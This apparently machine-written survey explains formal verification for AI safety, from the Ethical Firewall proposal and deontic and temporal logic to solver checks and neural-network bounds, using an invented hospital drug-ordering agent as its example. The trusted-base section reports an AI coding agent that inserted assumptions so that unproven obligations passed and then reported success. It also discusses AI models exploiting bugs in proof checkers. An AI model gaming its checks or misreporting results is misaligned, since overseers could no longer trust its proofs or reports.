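# Provably Safe and Ethical AI Architectures: Formal Verification, Tamper-Evident Logs and Self-Regulating Protocols

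## The proposal, its three parts and what a guarantee is

In provably safe AI, engineers write a specification, which is a set of rules for what an AI system may and may not do, stated precisely enough for a machine to check. They then prove mathematically that the system stays within those rules. The approach grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves that every behaviour of a described system meets its specification. Engineers have used formal verification on train controllers, flight software and reactor shutdown systems for decades. AI is harder to verify because a large model consists of billions of numbers that are learned rather than written by hand, and because many of the rules people want it to obey are ethical ones, which are rarely stated in a form a machine can check.

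Some researchers want to build safety and ethics into an AI system's architecture. They would write the ethical rules in logic, have the system prove that its decisions comply, log the proofs so that any tampering can be detected, and add a procedure that stops the system or calls in a person when risk rises.

### The Ethical Firewall Architecture

The clearest published version of this combination is the Ethical Firewall Architecture, from *Provable AI Ethics and Explainability in Medical and Educational AI Agents* (Thurzo, 2025). Andrej Thurzo, of the medical faculty at Comenius University in Bratislava, intends it for AI agents (AI models that take actions through tools, such as placing orders or sending messages) in hospitals and schools.

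The proposal's formal ethical specification states principles such as "do no harm" as axioms. Thurzo suggests writing them in deontic logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted", and temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "at some later time". One sample axiom is that a decision will never expose patient data. The system must prove that a decision satisfies the axioms before acting on it.

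A ledger then stores the decisions and their proofs. The system computes a short fingerprint of each proof and puts it on a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers, so that an outsider can later check whether anyone has changed the proof. Thurzo calls this record immutable, but "tamper-evident log" is more accurate because the cryptography makes changes detectable.

The remaining part is called "emotion-analogous" escalation, and Thurzo models it on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. The system keeps a running estimate of the probability of harm and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system either corrects course by itself or hands the decision to a person.

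Thurzo uses a medical example to show how the parts work together. A system recommends treatments under the rule that no recommendation may exceed the maximum safe dose, and a verification tool checks this rule before the system issues each recommendation. The ledger records the patient data, the rules and the result of the check. If the patient's measurements are unusual or clinical guidelines conflict, the system sends the case to a clinician and marks the uncertain points.

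Thurzo considers the constraints urgent because of the speed of machine learning. Thurzo argues that neural networks absorb in days or weeks what would take a human expert decades, that research agents now read and synthesise material from across the internet in minutes, and that large language models develop preferences their makers did not choose. Human reviewers already struggle with the volume of decisions, so the constraints have to be in place before the next jump in capability. The article dates from early 2025 and cites GPT-4 as an example of a highly general model. Progress since then has made the worry more pressing, but it has also greatly reduced the human work that proofs require, which Thurzo did not anticipate. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software and the mathematical annotations needed to verify it. An automatic prover confirmed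 all 49,280 of the resulting proof obligations, the small statements that together make up a proof. The human supervisor wrote no code and no proof steps. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort, although that figure rests on a single comparison.

Thurzo describes the Ethical Firewall as a conceptual framework and reports no implementation or experiment. In the peer-review record, one referee objected that the first draft had no case study and "remains very high level". The revision added the dosage illustration and a clause making the promised guarantees depend on solving problems of scale, conflicting values and the limits of verification. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (2025), a follow-up from the same department, develops the escalation part and acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of a benefit yet.

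Other groups have since proposed similar combinations. *The Missing Layer* (2026) sketches a system that logs every enforcement decision and the version of the specification in force at the time. The design in *SARC* (2026) holds any purchase order above a set value until a person approves or rejects it, and refuses the order if nobody answers in time.

### An invented hospital

Consider an invented hospital, with invented drugs and dose limits, where an AI agent drafts 2,000 medication orders a day. The agent reads the patient's chart, chooses a drug and a dose, and sends the order to the pharmacy. It works under three rules:

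- **R1:** No dose exceeds the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function.
- **R2:** The agent orders no high-risk drug without a prior approval that names the patient, the drug and the dose.
- **R3:** Do no harm.

R1 and R2 are nearly specifications already, because a program can check whether an order follows them using the order, the chart, the dose table and the list of approvals. Both are also safety properties, the technical term for specifications whose every violation happens at an identifiable moment. If the agent breaks R1, it does so by sending a particular order with too large a dose, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. The rule "every patient who needs a painkiller eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because however long a patient has waited, the drug may still come. Adding a 30-minute deadline would make it one. Engineers care about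 the difference because a checking component between the agent and the pharmacy can only block a violation that happens at an identifiable moment.

R3 is not a specification, because no program can test for harm until someone has decided what counts as harm, to whom, over what period and against what benefit. Doctors prescribe chemotherapy, for example, even though it harms patients. Thurzo accepts that no strict "do no harm" rule can settle a case in which every option hurts somebody, and refers such cases to a person.

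### System, specification, assumptions

Every guarantee has the form "system S meets specification P if assumptions A hold". People tend to leave out the assumptions when they quote a guarantee, and they scrutinize P less than they should.

For example, a painkiller might have a maximum single dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight in patients with healthy kidneys. S is a short program that receives the agent's proposed dose, calculates the maximum from the patient's chart, and sends the smaller of the two to the pharmacy. P is R1. The proof is that the smaller of two numbers never exceeds either, so the order stays within the maximum whatever the agent proposes. A consists of the assumptions that the chart correctly records the patient's weight in kilograms and healthy kidneys, that the figure of 15 is right, and that nothing alters the order on its way to the pharmacy.

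A child weighs 20 kg, so the maximum dose is 300 mg. The agent proposes 600 mg, but the program sends 300 mg instead, and the child is not harmed.

Now suppose a nurse typed the weight in pounds, as 44. The program computes a maximum of 660 mg and allows the 600 mg dose, which is twice the true limit. The proof contains no mistake, but A was false.

Suppose instead that the chart is right, and the agent orders 300 mg eight times in one day. The child gets 2,400 mg, twice the drug's safe daily total of 1,200 mg (60 mg per kilogram). A held and every order met P, but P limits only each dose and should also have limited the daily total.

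A false assumption can also be harmless. If the chart had shown 18 kg, the maximum would have been 270 mg and the child would have got slightly less than the limit. When A is false, the proof gives no information about the outcome.

Such faults occur in practice. In Philipp's project, the agent wrote part of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields in the formula that derives the encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed, and the opening handshake worked because it depends on only one of the two fields. The first encrypted packet failed when the software connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so the prover had no requirement to check it against. *Formal Raising* (2026), which tests an AI system's behaviour against ethical properties in logic, states that in general formal properties cannot settle which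 ethics a society should choose or make up for a wrong description of the world.

A well-stated guarantee looks rather narrow. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a verification tool, OSS-Verify, whose theorem is that the program terminates normally, with no memory fault or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB. S is the software library as one particular test program calls it, so the theorem doesn't cover other ways of calling the library. A includes the accuracy of a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. A reader can tell from this exactly what would have to go wrong for the guarantee to fail, which isn't possible with most claims of safe AI.

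### Proof and testing

The usual alternative to proof is to run the system on many cases and look for failures. Suppose the hospital replays 10,000 past cases through the agent, without the program that caps the dose, and finds no overdoses. If the true overdose rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 2,000 orders a day, that limit still allows 0.6 overdoses a day, or about 219 a year. To show with the same confidence that there would be less than one a year, the hospital would need about 2.2 million tests without an overdose, and the result would hold only for future patients who resemble the past ones.

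The one-line proof about the smaller of two numbers covers every weight and every proposed dose, including combinations that no tester would think of. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for medical-device software and cites the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro. The trains' developers proved the logic of the control software before writing the code, used no unit tests, and report no faults since the line opened in October 1998. That record is strong, but it comes from the developers themselves, and several of the people who cite it work for companies that sell verification. A train controller is also much easier to specify than a doctor's judgement.

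Testing has the advantage of running the actual program on an actual machine, so it also exercises all the assumptions nobody wrote down. That is how Philipp caught the swapped fields. A proof concerns a mathematical description and, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes, is only as good as that description.

Tests can also supply evidence for A. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) proves properties of a system for governing AI and states that the guarantees "do not transfer" if the running software departs from the formal model. To check whether it does, the project compared software and model on more than 70,000 random command sequences and found no disagreement. By the same arithmetic as before, the rate of disagreement is probably below 1 in 23,000 for sequences like those, so the guarantees for the running software still depend on evidence from a sample.

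### Certificates and the trusted base

A proof that can take enormous effort to find is often easy to check. To show that 8,051 is not prime, someone has to search for factors, but anyone who sees "83 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, a mathematical object that lets a small checker confirm a proof without repeating the search. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes the version that proof software uses. The software stores the whole low-level proof, perhaps several megabytes, and a small independent program checks that each step follows one of a few logical rules.

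It makes sense to let AI models write proofs because a proof checker goes over everything they produce, so nobody has to trust the models. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that gave most of its proof work to AI agents on this basis.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that agents attach certificates to individual actions, which is close to Thurzo's idea. Gabbay translates logical rules into arithmetic in which zero means "true" and any positive number means "false". For R2, each patient and drug has a number, and the result is the sum of the squared differences between the order and the approval in each field. If the approval is for patient 17, drug 4 and 300 mg, but the order is for 350 mg of the same drug for the same patient, the sum is 0 + 0 + 50², or 2,500, and the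 order fails. Only an exact match gives zero. Cryptographic methods can then produce a compact proof that the sum is zero, if necessary without revealing the patient's data. Gabbay notes that such a certificate does not show that the rule itself was right.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including the proof checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine code, and the hardware. Two recent episodes involving Lean, a programming language for writing machine-checked proofs, show how the trusted base can fail.

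In April 2026, kirancodes used an AI agent to attack lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Over 105 million randomised test runs, the attacking agent found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, but none in the application code. A 156-byte file could trigger the fault. The archive reader, which had never been verified, also crashed.

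The second failure was in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a bug in the kernel made it possible to get any statement accepted, and Kumar had also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

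An honest proof is unlikely to hit a hole like that by accident, but an AI model under pressure to get proofs accepted might exploit one. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. Kumar's false proof was made with AI assistance, so it seems unwise to assume that a sufficiently capable model would leave a bug in the checker unexploited.

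### Cryptographic hashes

The fingerprint on Thurzo's ledger is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and if the function is cryptographic, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Finding another file that matches a given hash by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros.

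Suppose the hospital publishes the hash of Monday's order file on Monday night. If someone changes a dose from 300 mg to 600 mg on Tuesday, the file no longer matches the hash, and anyone with a copy of the published hash can tell. The method fails if that person can also replace the published hash. A match also doesn't show that 300 mg was the right dose, or that the file contained all of Monday's orders.

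### The order of the work

The hospital's engineers start by writing R1 and R2 in logic, along with as much of R3 as they can. They prove what they can about the AI model and the ordinary code around it, and then about what the orders do to patients, which requires a mathematical model of how actions change the world. Those proofs will have gaps, so the engineers put a gate between the agent and the pharmacy to check each order and block the ones that break a rule. They keep a tamper-evident log and get signed evidence from the hardware of which software was running. They also decide how much risk should stop the system or bring in a clinician. When someone updates the model or changes its instructions, they have to find out which guarantees still hold. An outsider judging the hospital's claim that its agent is "provably safe" has to assess the combined result of all these steps.

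## Writing ethical rules that a machine can check

R2 forbids high-risk drugs "without a prior approval". A nurse would know what that means, but for a program the rule must specify how old the approval may be, whether one approval covers two orders, and whether an approval for 300 mg covers an order for 250 mg. Engineers have to settle these questions when they write the rule in logic. They mostly use temporal and deontic logic, the two that Thurzo suggests.

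### Temporal logic, R1 and R2

Temporal logic treats a system's behaviour as a sequence of moments, with certain facts true at each. Amir Pnueli proposed it for checking programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to the "and", "not" and "if … then" of ordinary logic:

- **always** *p*: *p* is true now and at every later moment.
- **eventually** *p*: *p* is true now or at some later moment.
- **once** *p*: *p* is true now or was true at some earlier moment.

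Suppose a pharmacist approves an order at 09:00, the agent sends it at 09:05, and a nurse gives the drug at 09:20. At 09:05, "once approved" and "eventually given" are both true. At 09:00, "once sent" is still false.

R1 then takes three lines:

> always, for every order *o*:
> if the agent sends *o*,
> then dose(*o*) ≤ limit(drug, weight, kidney function)

The first line makes the rule cover every order at every moment. The second applies it only when the agent sends something, so a discarded draft can't break it. The third compares two numbers. The logic doesn't contain the limits, so pharmacists have to supply them as a table.

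To catch repeated doses, the engineers add a second rule with a different last line, which requires that the total sent for this patient and drug over the past 24 hours, including *o*, not exceed the daily limit. With a limit of 1,200 mg, a fifth 300 mg dose within 24 hours breaks the rule.

R2 looks just as easy:

> always, for every order *o*:
> if the agent sends *o* and its drug is on the high-risk list,
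> then once approved(patient, drug, dose)

But "once" has no time limit, and an approval can be reused. If the pharmacist approves 300 mg of drug 4 for patient 17 at 09:00, the agent may send that order at 09:05, again at 09:10, and again next year. A better last line requires an approval from the past 24 hours that the agent has not already used to send an order. Metric temporal logic adds such time limits to the operators. The engineers chose the 24-hour limit and the single-use condition, which were not in the English rule, so somebody with clinical authority ought to confirm them.

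### Deontic logic

Unlike temporal logic, which describes what happens, deontic logic describes what ought to happen. Its formulas are about what logicians call acceptable worlds, which are all the ways things could go in which everyone does what they should. Something is obligatory if it happens in all of these worlds, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. The other two terms can therefore be defined from "obligatory". "Forbidden *p*" means "obligatory not-*p*", and "permitted *p*" means "not forbidden *p*". Standard deontic logic also assumes that there is at least one acceptable world, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

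In deontic logic, "obligatory *p*" does not imply *p*, because agents break rules. A component that only has to block overdoses doesn't need deontic logic, since R1, written in temporal logic, already specifies which orders to block. Deontic logic is useful when engineers want to state who may waive a rule or what someone should do after a breach.

### Why "do no harm" resists

Anyone can write R3 as "always forbidden: harm(*o*)", but working out harm(*o*) takes at least four decisions.

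Suppose that of 100 patients who go without a blood thinner for a year, 5 have a stroke and 1 has a serious bleed, while of 100 who take it, 2 have a stroke and 3 have a serious bleed. Does ordering the drug do harm?

The engineers first need a baseline. Compared with no treatment, the drug causes 2 extra bleeds and prevents 3 strokes. Compared with a rival drug that leads to 2 strokes and 2 bleeds, it causes 1 extra bleed and prevents no strokes.

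They also need a time horizon. If most of the bleeds come in the first month while the strokes are spread over the year, a rule with a one-month horizon counts nearly all the harm and little of the benefit.

A probability threshold can also leave a patient at greater risk. The rule "Order nothing with more than a 2% chance of serious harm" forbids a drug with a 3% risk of bleeding, even when the patient has a 5% risk of stroke without it.

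Finally, the engineers have to decide how much a bleed counts relative to a stroke, which neither logic nor pharmacology can settle. If the two count the same, the untreated group suffers 6 units of harm and the treated group 5, so the agent should order the drug. If a bleed counts double, the totals are 7 and 8, so the agent shouldn't order it.

So the engineers write separate rules for the parts of R3 that they can state formally. The agent must not order a drug if the patient's chart records an allergy to it, or order two drugs that are listed as a dangerous pair. Clinicians remain responsible for the rest of R3.

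### Duties that arise from broken duties

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The hospital has the same problem:

1. The agent ought to keep the dose within the limit.
2. It ought to be that, if the dose is within the limit, the agent raises no alarm.
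3. If the dose is over the limit, the agent ought to raise an alarm.
4. The dose is over the limit.

These statements lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, although they seem compatible. Statement 1 means that the dose is within the limit in every acceptable world. Statement 2 then implies that there is no alarm in any of those worlds, so silence is obligatory. But statements 3 and 4 make the alarm obligatory. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so a prover given these four statements could also prove that a tenfold overdose is permitted.

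Rewording statement 2 or 3 to match the other doesn't help much, because the reworded rule loses its content. If statement 3 takes the form of statement 2, it becomes "it ought to be that, if the dose is over the limit, the agent raises an alarm." No acceptable world contains an overdose, so the sentence would be true with any action in place of the alarm, including "the agent deletes the record". If statement 2 takes the form of statement 3, it follows from statement 4 alone, because its condition is false.

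The usual fix is conditional obligation, written O(*p* | *q*) and read "*p* is obligatory given *q*". Logicians rank the possible worlds from best to worst. In this example, the order is a correct dose with no alarm, a correct dose with a false alarm, an overdose with an alarm, and an overdose with no alarm. To find the duties given an overdose, they look only at the worlds with an overdose. The best of these have an alarm, so sounding the alarm is obligatory given an overdose. This doesn't contradict the duty to stay silent given a correct dose, which still holds.

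The reasoner still needs information about which facts to take as given. José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic distinguishes what would be ideal from what is obligatory once certain facts are fixed. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites the 2022 revision of this logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes software that automates many of the logics that can handle such puzzles, so engineers don't have to write a prover for each.

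Another repair makes the two duties apply at different times. Until the agent sends the order, it must send a correct one, and afterwards it must raise the alarm. That doesn't help when both duties apply at once, as in "the ward should store no concentrated potassium, but if it does, the cupboard must be locked".

For this hospital, plain temporal logic may be enough. The engineers keep R1 and add "always, if the agent sends an overdose, it raises an alarm within one minute". If the agent sends an overdose and raises the alarm in time, it has broken R1 but kept the new rule, and no contradiction arises.

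### Court scores and loan decisions

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combined deontic and temporal logic and applied them to fairness and explainability. They start from axioms, such as "an ethical system is always fair" and "a biased system is not ethical", and derive theorems. Some of the theorems add little. For example, one theorem is that a biased system that keeps learning will eventually lose its bias in use, which an axiom already assumes.

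They then examined example datasets for two systems: COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a loan approval system. They wrote five rules for each and linked every term in the rules to a column of data. For example, a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as labelling someone a likely reoffender. They used the solver Z3, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true or proves that there are none, to check the rules against the recorded decisions. COMPAS failed three rules and the loan system failed two, so Priya and Rao concluded that neither is ethical. They note that they did not check the inner workings of either model.

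Several of the formulas don't match the English beside them. One loan rule is meant to make the system decide every application, but its formula only requires each application to be "approved or not approved". Any system would pass this check, as the loan system did, because an undecided application also counts as "not approved".

A COMPAS rule is meant to forbid labelling people with no prior offences as reoffenders. The printed formula is "forbidden: *if* no prior offences, *then* labelled". An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so forbidding it requires that everyone in the data have no prior offences and that no one be labelled. No real court dataset could meet that requirement. The rule should use "and" instead of "if … then". The loan rule against deciding on gender has the same fault and, as printed, requires every applicant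 to be a woman whom the lender rejects.

The rule against labelling people because of race is harder to repair. Written with "and", it would forbid the system from ever labelling a Black defendant. "Because of race" means that the label would change if the person's race changed and everything else stayed the same. Checking that requires comparing two runs of the system, but a formula in ordinary temporal logic describes only one run at a time.

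The formula for the rule that similar applicants get the same decision does match the rule. The loan data violated it, so at least two people with similar credit scores and incomes got different decisions. Priya and Rao report this as a gender disparity, but the formula doesn't mention gender. They show that researchers can give ethical rules to a solver, but their conclusions about the two systems are weakly supported.

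### Choosing the least bad plan

Researchers in machine ethics had been building systems of this kind for years. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype governor for military robots, which stores constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. When the robot proposes a lethal action that breaks a constraint, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software so that it can try again, and warns the operator. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin mentioned a version for health care.

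Holding fire is a sensible default for a weapon, but in a hospital doing nothing can kill the patient, and sometimes every available option breaks some rule.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, dealt with this by ranking the principles. In one of their scenarios, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Its principles, from least to most serious, are to avoid damaging itself (1), hitting airport equipment (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4). Turning left risks breaking 1 and 2, because runway lights are on that side. Turning right risks breaking 1 and 3, because a member of staff has wandered onto the airfield. Going straight on risks breaking 4.

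The aircraft chooses the plan whose most serious possible breach of a principle is the least serious. If two plans tie, it counts how many principles of that rank each breaks, then moves down to the next rank. The worst ranks here are 2, 3 and 4, so it turns left.

The method takes no account of how likely or how bad a violation is. A one-in-a-million chance of grazing somebody outranks the certain destruction of the runway lights. The ranks are also easy to get wrong. In the program listing printed for this scenario, they are reversed, from 4 for the drone itself to 1 for the manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, that would send the drone straight at the manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that the prototype turned left, so the listing is presumably a misprint, but nothing in the logic would have detected the error.

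Chisholm's puzzle doesn't arise in this scheme because no new duty has to take effect when an old one is violated. All the principles apply at once, and their ranking determines which to sacrifice.

A model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a described system, can then prove the selection correct. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) showed in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that their agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The proof still holds if the agent lands on people in a field it wrongly believes is empty.

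In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use such proofs to check both whether a program follows its ranking and whether the ranking is any good. To check that a robot followed its ranking, they used Asimov's laws as a test case and had the model checker try every possible comparison of two or three tasks under each law. The robot chose a task that broke the third law (protect yourself) only when every alternative broke the first or second law. To check whether a ranking is good, they use scenarios with an agreed answer. In one, an aircraft making an emergency landing has up to four sites available, and the checker confirmed that it lands on a public road only when there is no empty field.

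Their best evidence that scenarios are necessary is a smart home whose rules stopped it from evacuating people during a fire. The home followed the doctrine of double effect, an old Catholic principle for actions with both good and bad results. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one. The developers gave "people are safe" a value of +10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed the lights to see their way out. The lights were then a bad result serving as the means to a good one, so the doctrine forbade the home to turn them on and evacuate people. Every line of the model looks reasonable, and most reviewers would probably have approved it. The developers could not agree on a fix at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of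 the lights, so that it no longer counts as a means.

### Translating policy with language models

Hospitals have hundreds of pages of policy, and few people can write temporal logic. Engineers now use language models to do the translation.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the written policy. A program reads the tool descriptions and lists the actions and data fields that rules may refer to. A language model then drafts the rules in Cedar, a language for access rules. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and sends any errors back to the model for up to three retries. Another language model judges whether the rules match the English. The loop ends when both checks pass. No person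 reviews the rules within the loop, although Mondl and colleagues point out that engineers can read and audit Cedar.

They tested the method on recordings of AI agents working with simulated medical records. The policy had 88 rules, which GPT-5.2 had drafted for an earlier project by Hong and colleagues, who had hand-coded 23 of them. Across the three set-ups with ordinary tasks, 259 recorded runs included an attempt to write to a patient's record, and the new rules blocked 253 of them.

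Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign of wider coverage, but these were ordinary tasks, and a hospital would switch the rules off if they blocked 98% of its agent's attempts to write anything down. The two rules that blocked most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm. A recording cannot show whether an agent that knew about those rules would have asked for confirmation, so the block rates don't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. The paper also doesn't report how often a translated rule differs in meaning from the original.

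The published formal rules lose some of the policy's meaning. Four of the policy's eight sections have no formal rules, because they concern matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself. One Cedar rule forbids marking a request as urgent unless the user asked for that. The rule is exact, but it depends on software that searches the user's messages for words such as "urgent" and "asap", and a message that reads "this is not urgent" could well satisfy that search.

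Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether a formal rule captures its intended meaning, and that the practical task is to make that judgment easier. One method tests the rule on examples before any program exists. The rule should accept every correct example and reject versions altered to contain a plausible mistake. In one case, a model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every item in the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but automated tests showed that a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

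The hospital can do the same with R1. A pharmacist collects 20 correct order histories and makes a faulty copy of each: ten with a dose ten times too high, five with a weight-based dose meant for a heavier patient, and five with a correct dose repeated too often. Suppose the original R1 accepts all 20 correct histories and rejects every faulty copy except the five with repeated doses. The engineers then know that R1 needs a daily limit.

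Another method is to find cases where different readings of a rule give different results, and ask the user about them. For R2, the question might be whether an approval for 300 mg covers an order for 250 mg. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers used TiCoder, a tool of this kind, to judge code written by AI. The share of correct judgements rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but a busy pharmacist can answer a yes-or-no question about a concrete case.

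### What a solver finds and what it misses

Once the rules are written in logic, a solver can check whether they conflict. Suppose R1 caps a dose of the painkiller at 15 mg per kilogram, and the hospital adds R4, which requires that every patient in severe pain get at least 400 mg within 30 minutes. The engineers use Z3 to check whether there could be a patient for whom no dose satisfies both rules. Z3 returns an example, such as a patient in severe pain who weighs 20 kg. The rules conflict for every such patient under about 26.7 kg, because the R1 cap is then below 400 mg.

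Engineers can miss a conflict if they ask the solver only whether the rules can all be true together. The solver finds one case that satisfies every rule, such as a 70 kg adult and a 500 mg dose, and reports no problem. The rules that Mondl and colleagues published contain a conflict of this sort. One blocks any service request that states a priority other than "stat", hospital shorthand for "immediately". Another blocks "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A "stat" request satisfies both if the user asked for urgency, so both can be true together, but a request marked "routine" is always blocked.

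Engineers can find an empty rule by using a solver to check whether any behaviour could break it. No behaviour can break "approved or not approved", so Priya and Rao could have caught that formula with the solver they already had running. Their axioms should be checked in a similar way. Under one axiom, any system with an add-on explanation tool is ethical, and under another, no biased system is ethical. Together they imply that a system with an add-on explanation tool cannot be biased.

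The solver can't detect a missing rule on its own, because there is no formula for it to examine. R1 and R2 in their original form don't conflict, and neither is empty, yet they put no limit on the daily total. The solver could flag this only if it were given the limit, which is the missing rule. It can still help a person notice the gap. If the engineers ask for the largest daily total that the rules allow, the solver will report that there isn't one, and a pharmacist will see the problem at once. But someone has to think of asking about daily totals.

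### Who chooses the rules

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2018) argue that ethicists should determine the principles by consensus, and that they are likely to agree in many of the areas where people will use autonomous systems. In practice, professionals and committees often draft the rules. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which covers research using financial data to study mental health, took its rules from an institutional ethics review, a data protection assessment, published research and the EU's AI Act.

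Experts, rather than a public vote, should set the dose limit in R1, because it depends on how the kidneys clear a drug. Experts also know the rare cases, and a hospital can hold a named pharmacist responsible for the table of limits.

Pharmacists can estimate how often bleeds and strokes happen, but patients have at least as good a claim to be heard on how bad each is to live with. Public deliberation, in which a cross-section of people hear evidence and argue before they decide, gives the people who bear the risk a say in how to weigh a bleed against a stroke. They may also name harms that the experts left out, such as being too drowsy to recognise a visiting daughter, and so supply some of the missing rules that no solver can find.

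Deliberation is slow and expensive, and a majority can override the interests of a small group of patients. The results may also depend on how the question is worded. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in how researchers present this problem greatly change what people think is right. Ethicists disagree about it too, so leaving the question to experts doesn't resolve the disagreement.

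Pharmacists should set the limits, and a panel that includes patients should set the weights. Both groups should then check what the finished rules do in particular cases. The smart home's owners, for example, would have learned far more from one simulated fire at night than from reading the formulas.

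## Proving properties of neural networks and of ordinary code

The hospital's agent consists of a neural network and a good deal of ordinary code around it, such as the parser that reads the chart and the one-line program that caps each dose. With R1 and R2 written in logic, the engineers can try to prove that the network and the code satisfy them, but they will be able to prove much more about the code.

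### A network with two inputs

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Most steps multiply some inputs by fixed numbers, called parameters, and add up the results. Between these steps, the network applies functions such as ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers verify a network by proving that every input in one specified region produces an output in another.

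Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

> ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Each ReLU is one neuron. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each step can take. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron has the same range, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound doesn't settle whether the specification holds. It is loose because interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, but they can't both be 1. The first reaches 1 only if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the second only if those values are swapped.

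Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 is at least x2, the second neuron is 0 and the output is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is below x2, the first neuron is 0 and the output is x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the specification holds. If the specification had been "never above 0.9", the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would have been a counterexample.

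A better bounding method can avoid the split. When a number z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The first neuron is therefore at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and the second at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When these bounds are added, the inputs cancel, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1. This method, called linear bound propagation, carries such lines through a network layer by layer. Unlike interval arithmetic, it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs.

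In deeper networks even linear bounds are somewhat loose, and the error builds up from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that bounding methods "can make stupid mistakes", though they work well in practice. Modern verifiers therefore combine bounding with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input region and also searches for a counterexample. If neither step gives an answer, it splits the problem in two and repeats both steps on each half, discarding every piece for which the bound proves the property. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

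### Why the cost grows

A verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. In the small network, halving both input ranges gives four squares, and plain interval arithmetic proves a maximum of 1 on each. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, which are still easy to check. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels gives a network 3,072 inputs, and halving each would produce about 10^925 boxes.

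For images, verifiers usually split on the sign of a neuron's input instead, treating positive and negative as separate cases. With 300 undecided neurons there can be 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds can show that many neurons' inputs never change sign within the region, and can eliminate most of the remaining combinations early, but they don't always do so.

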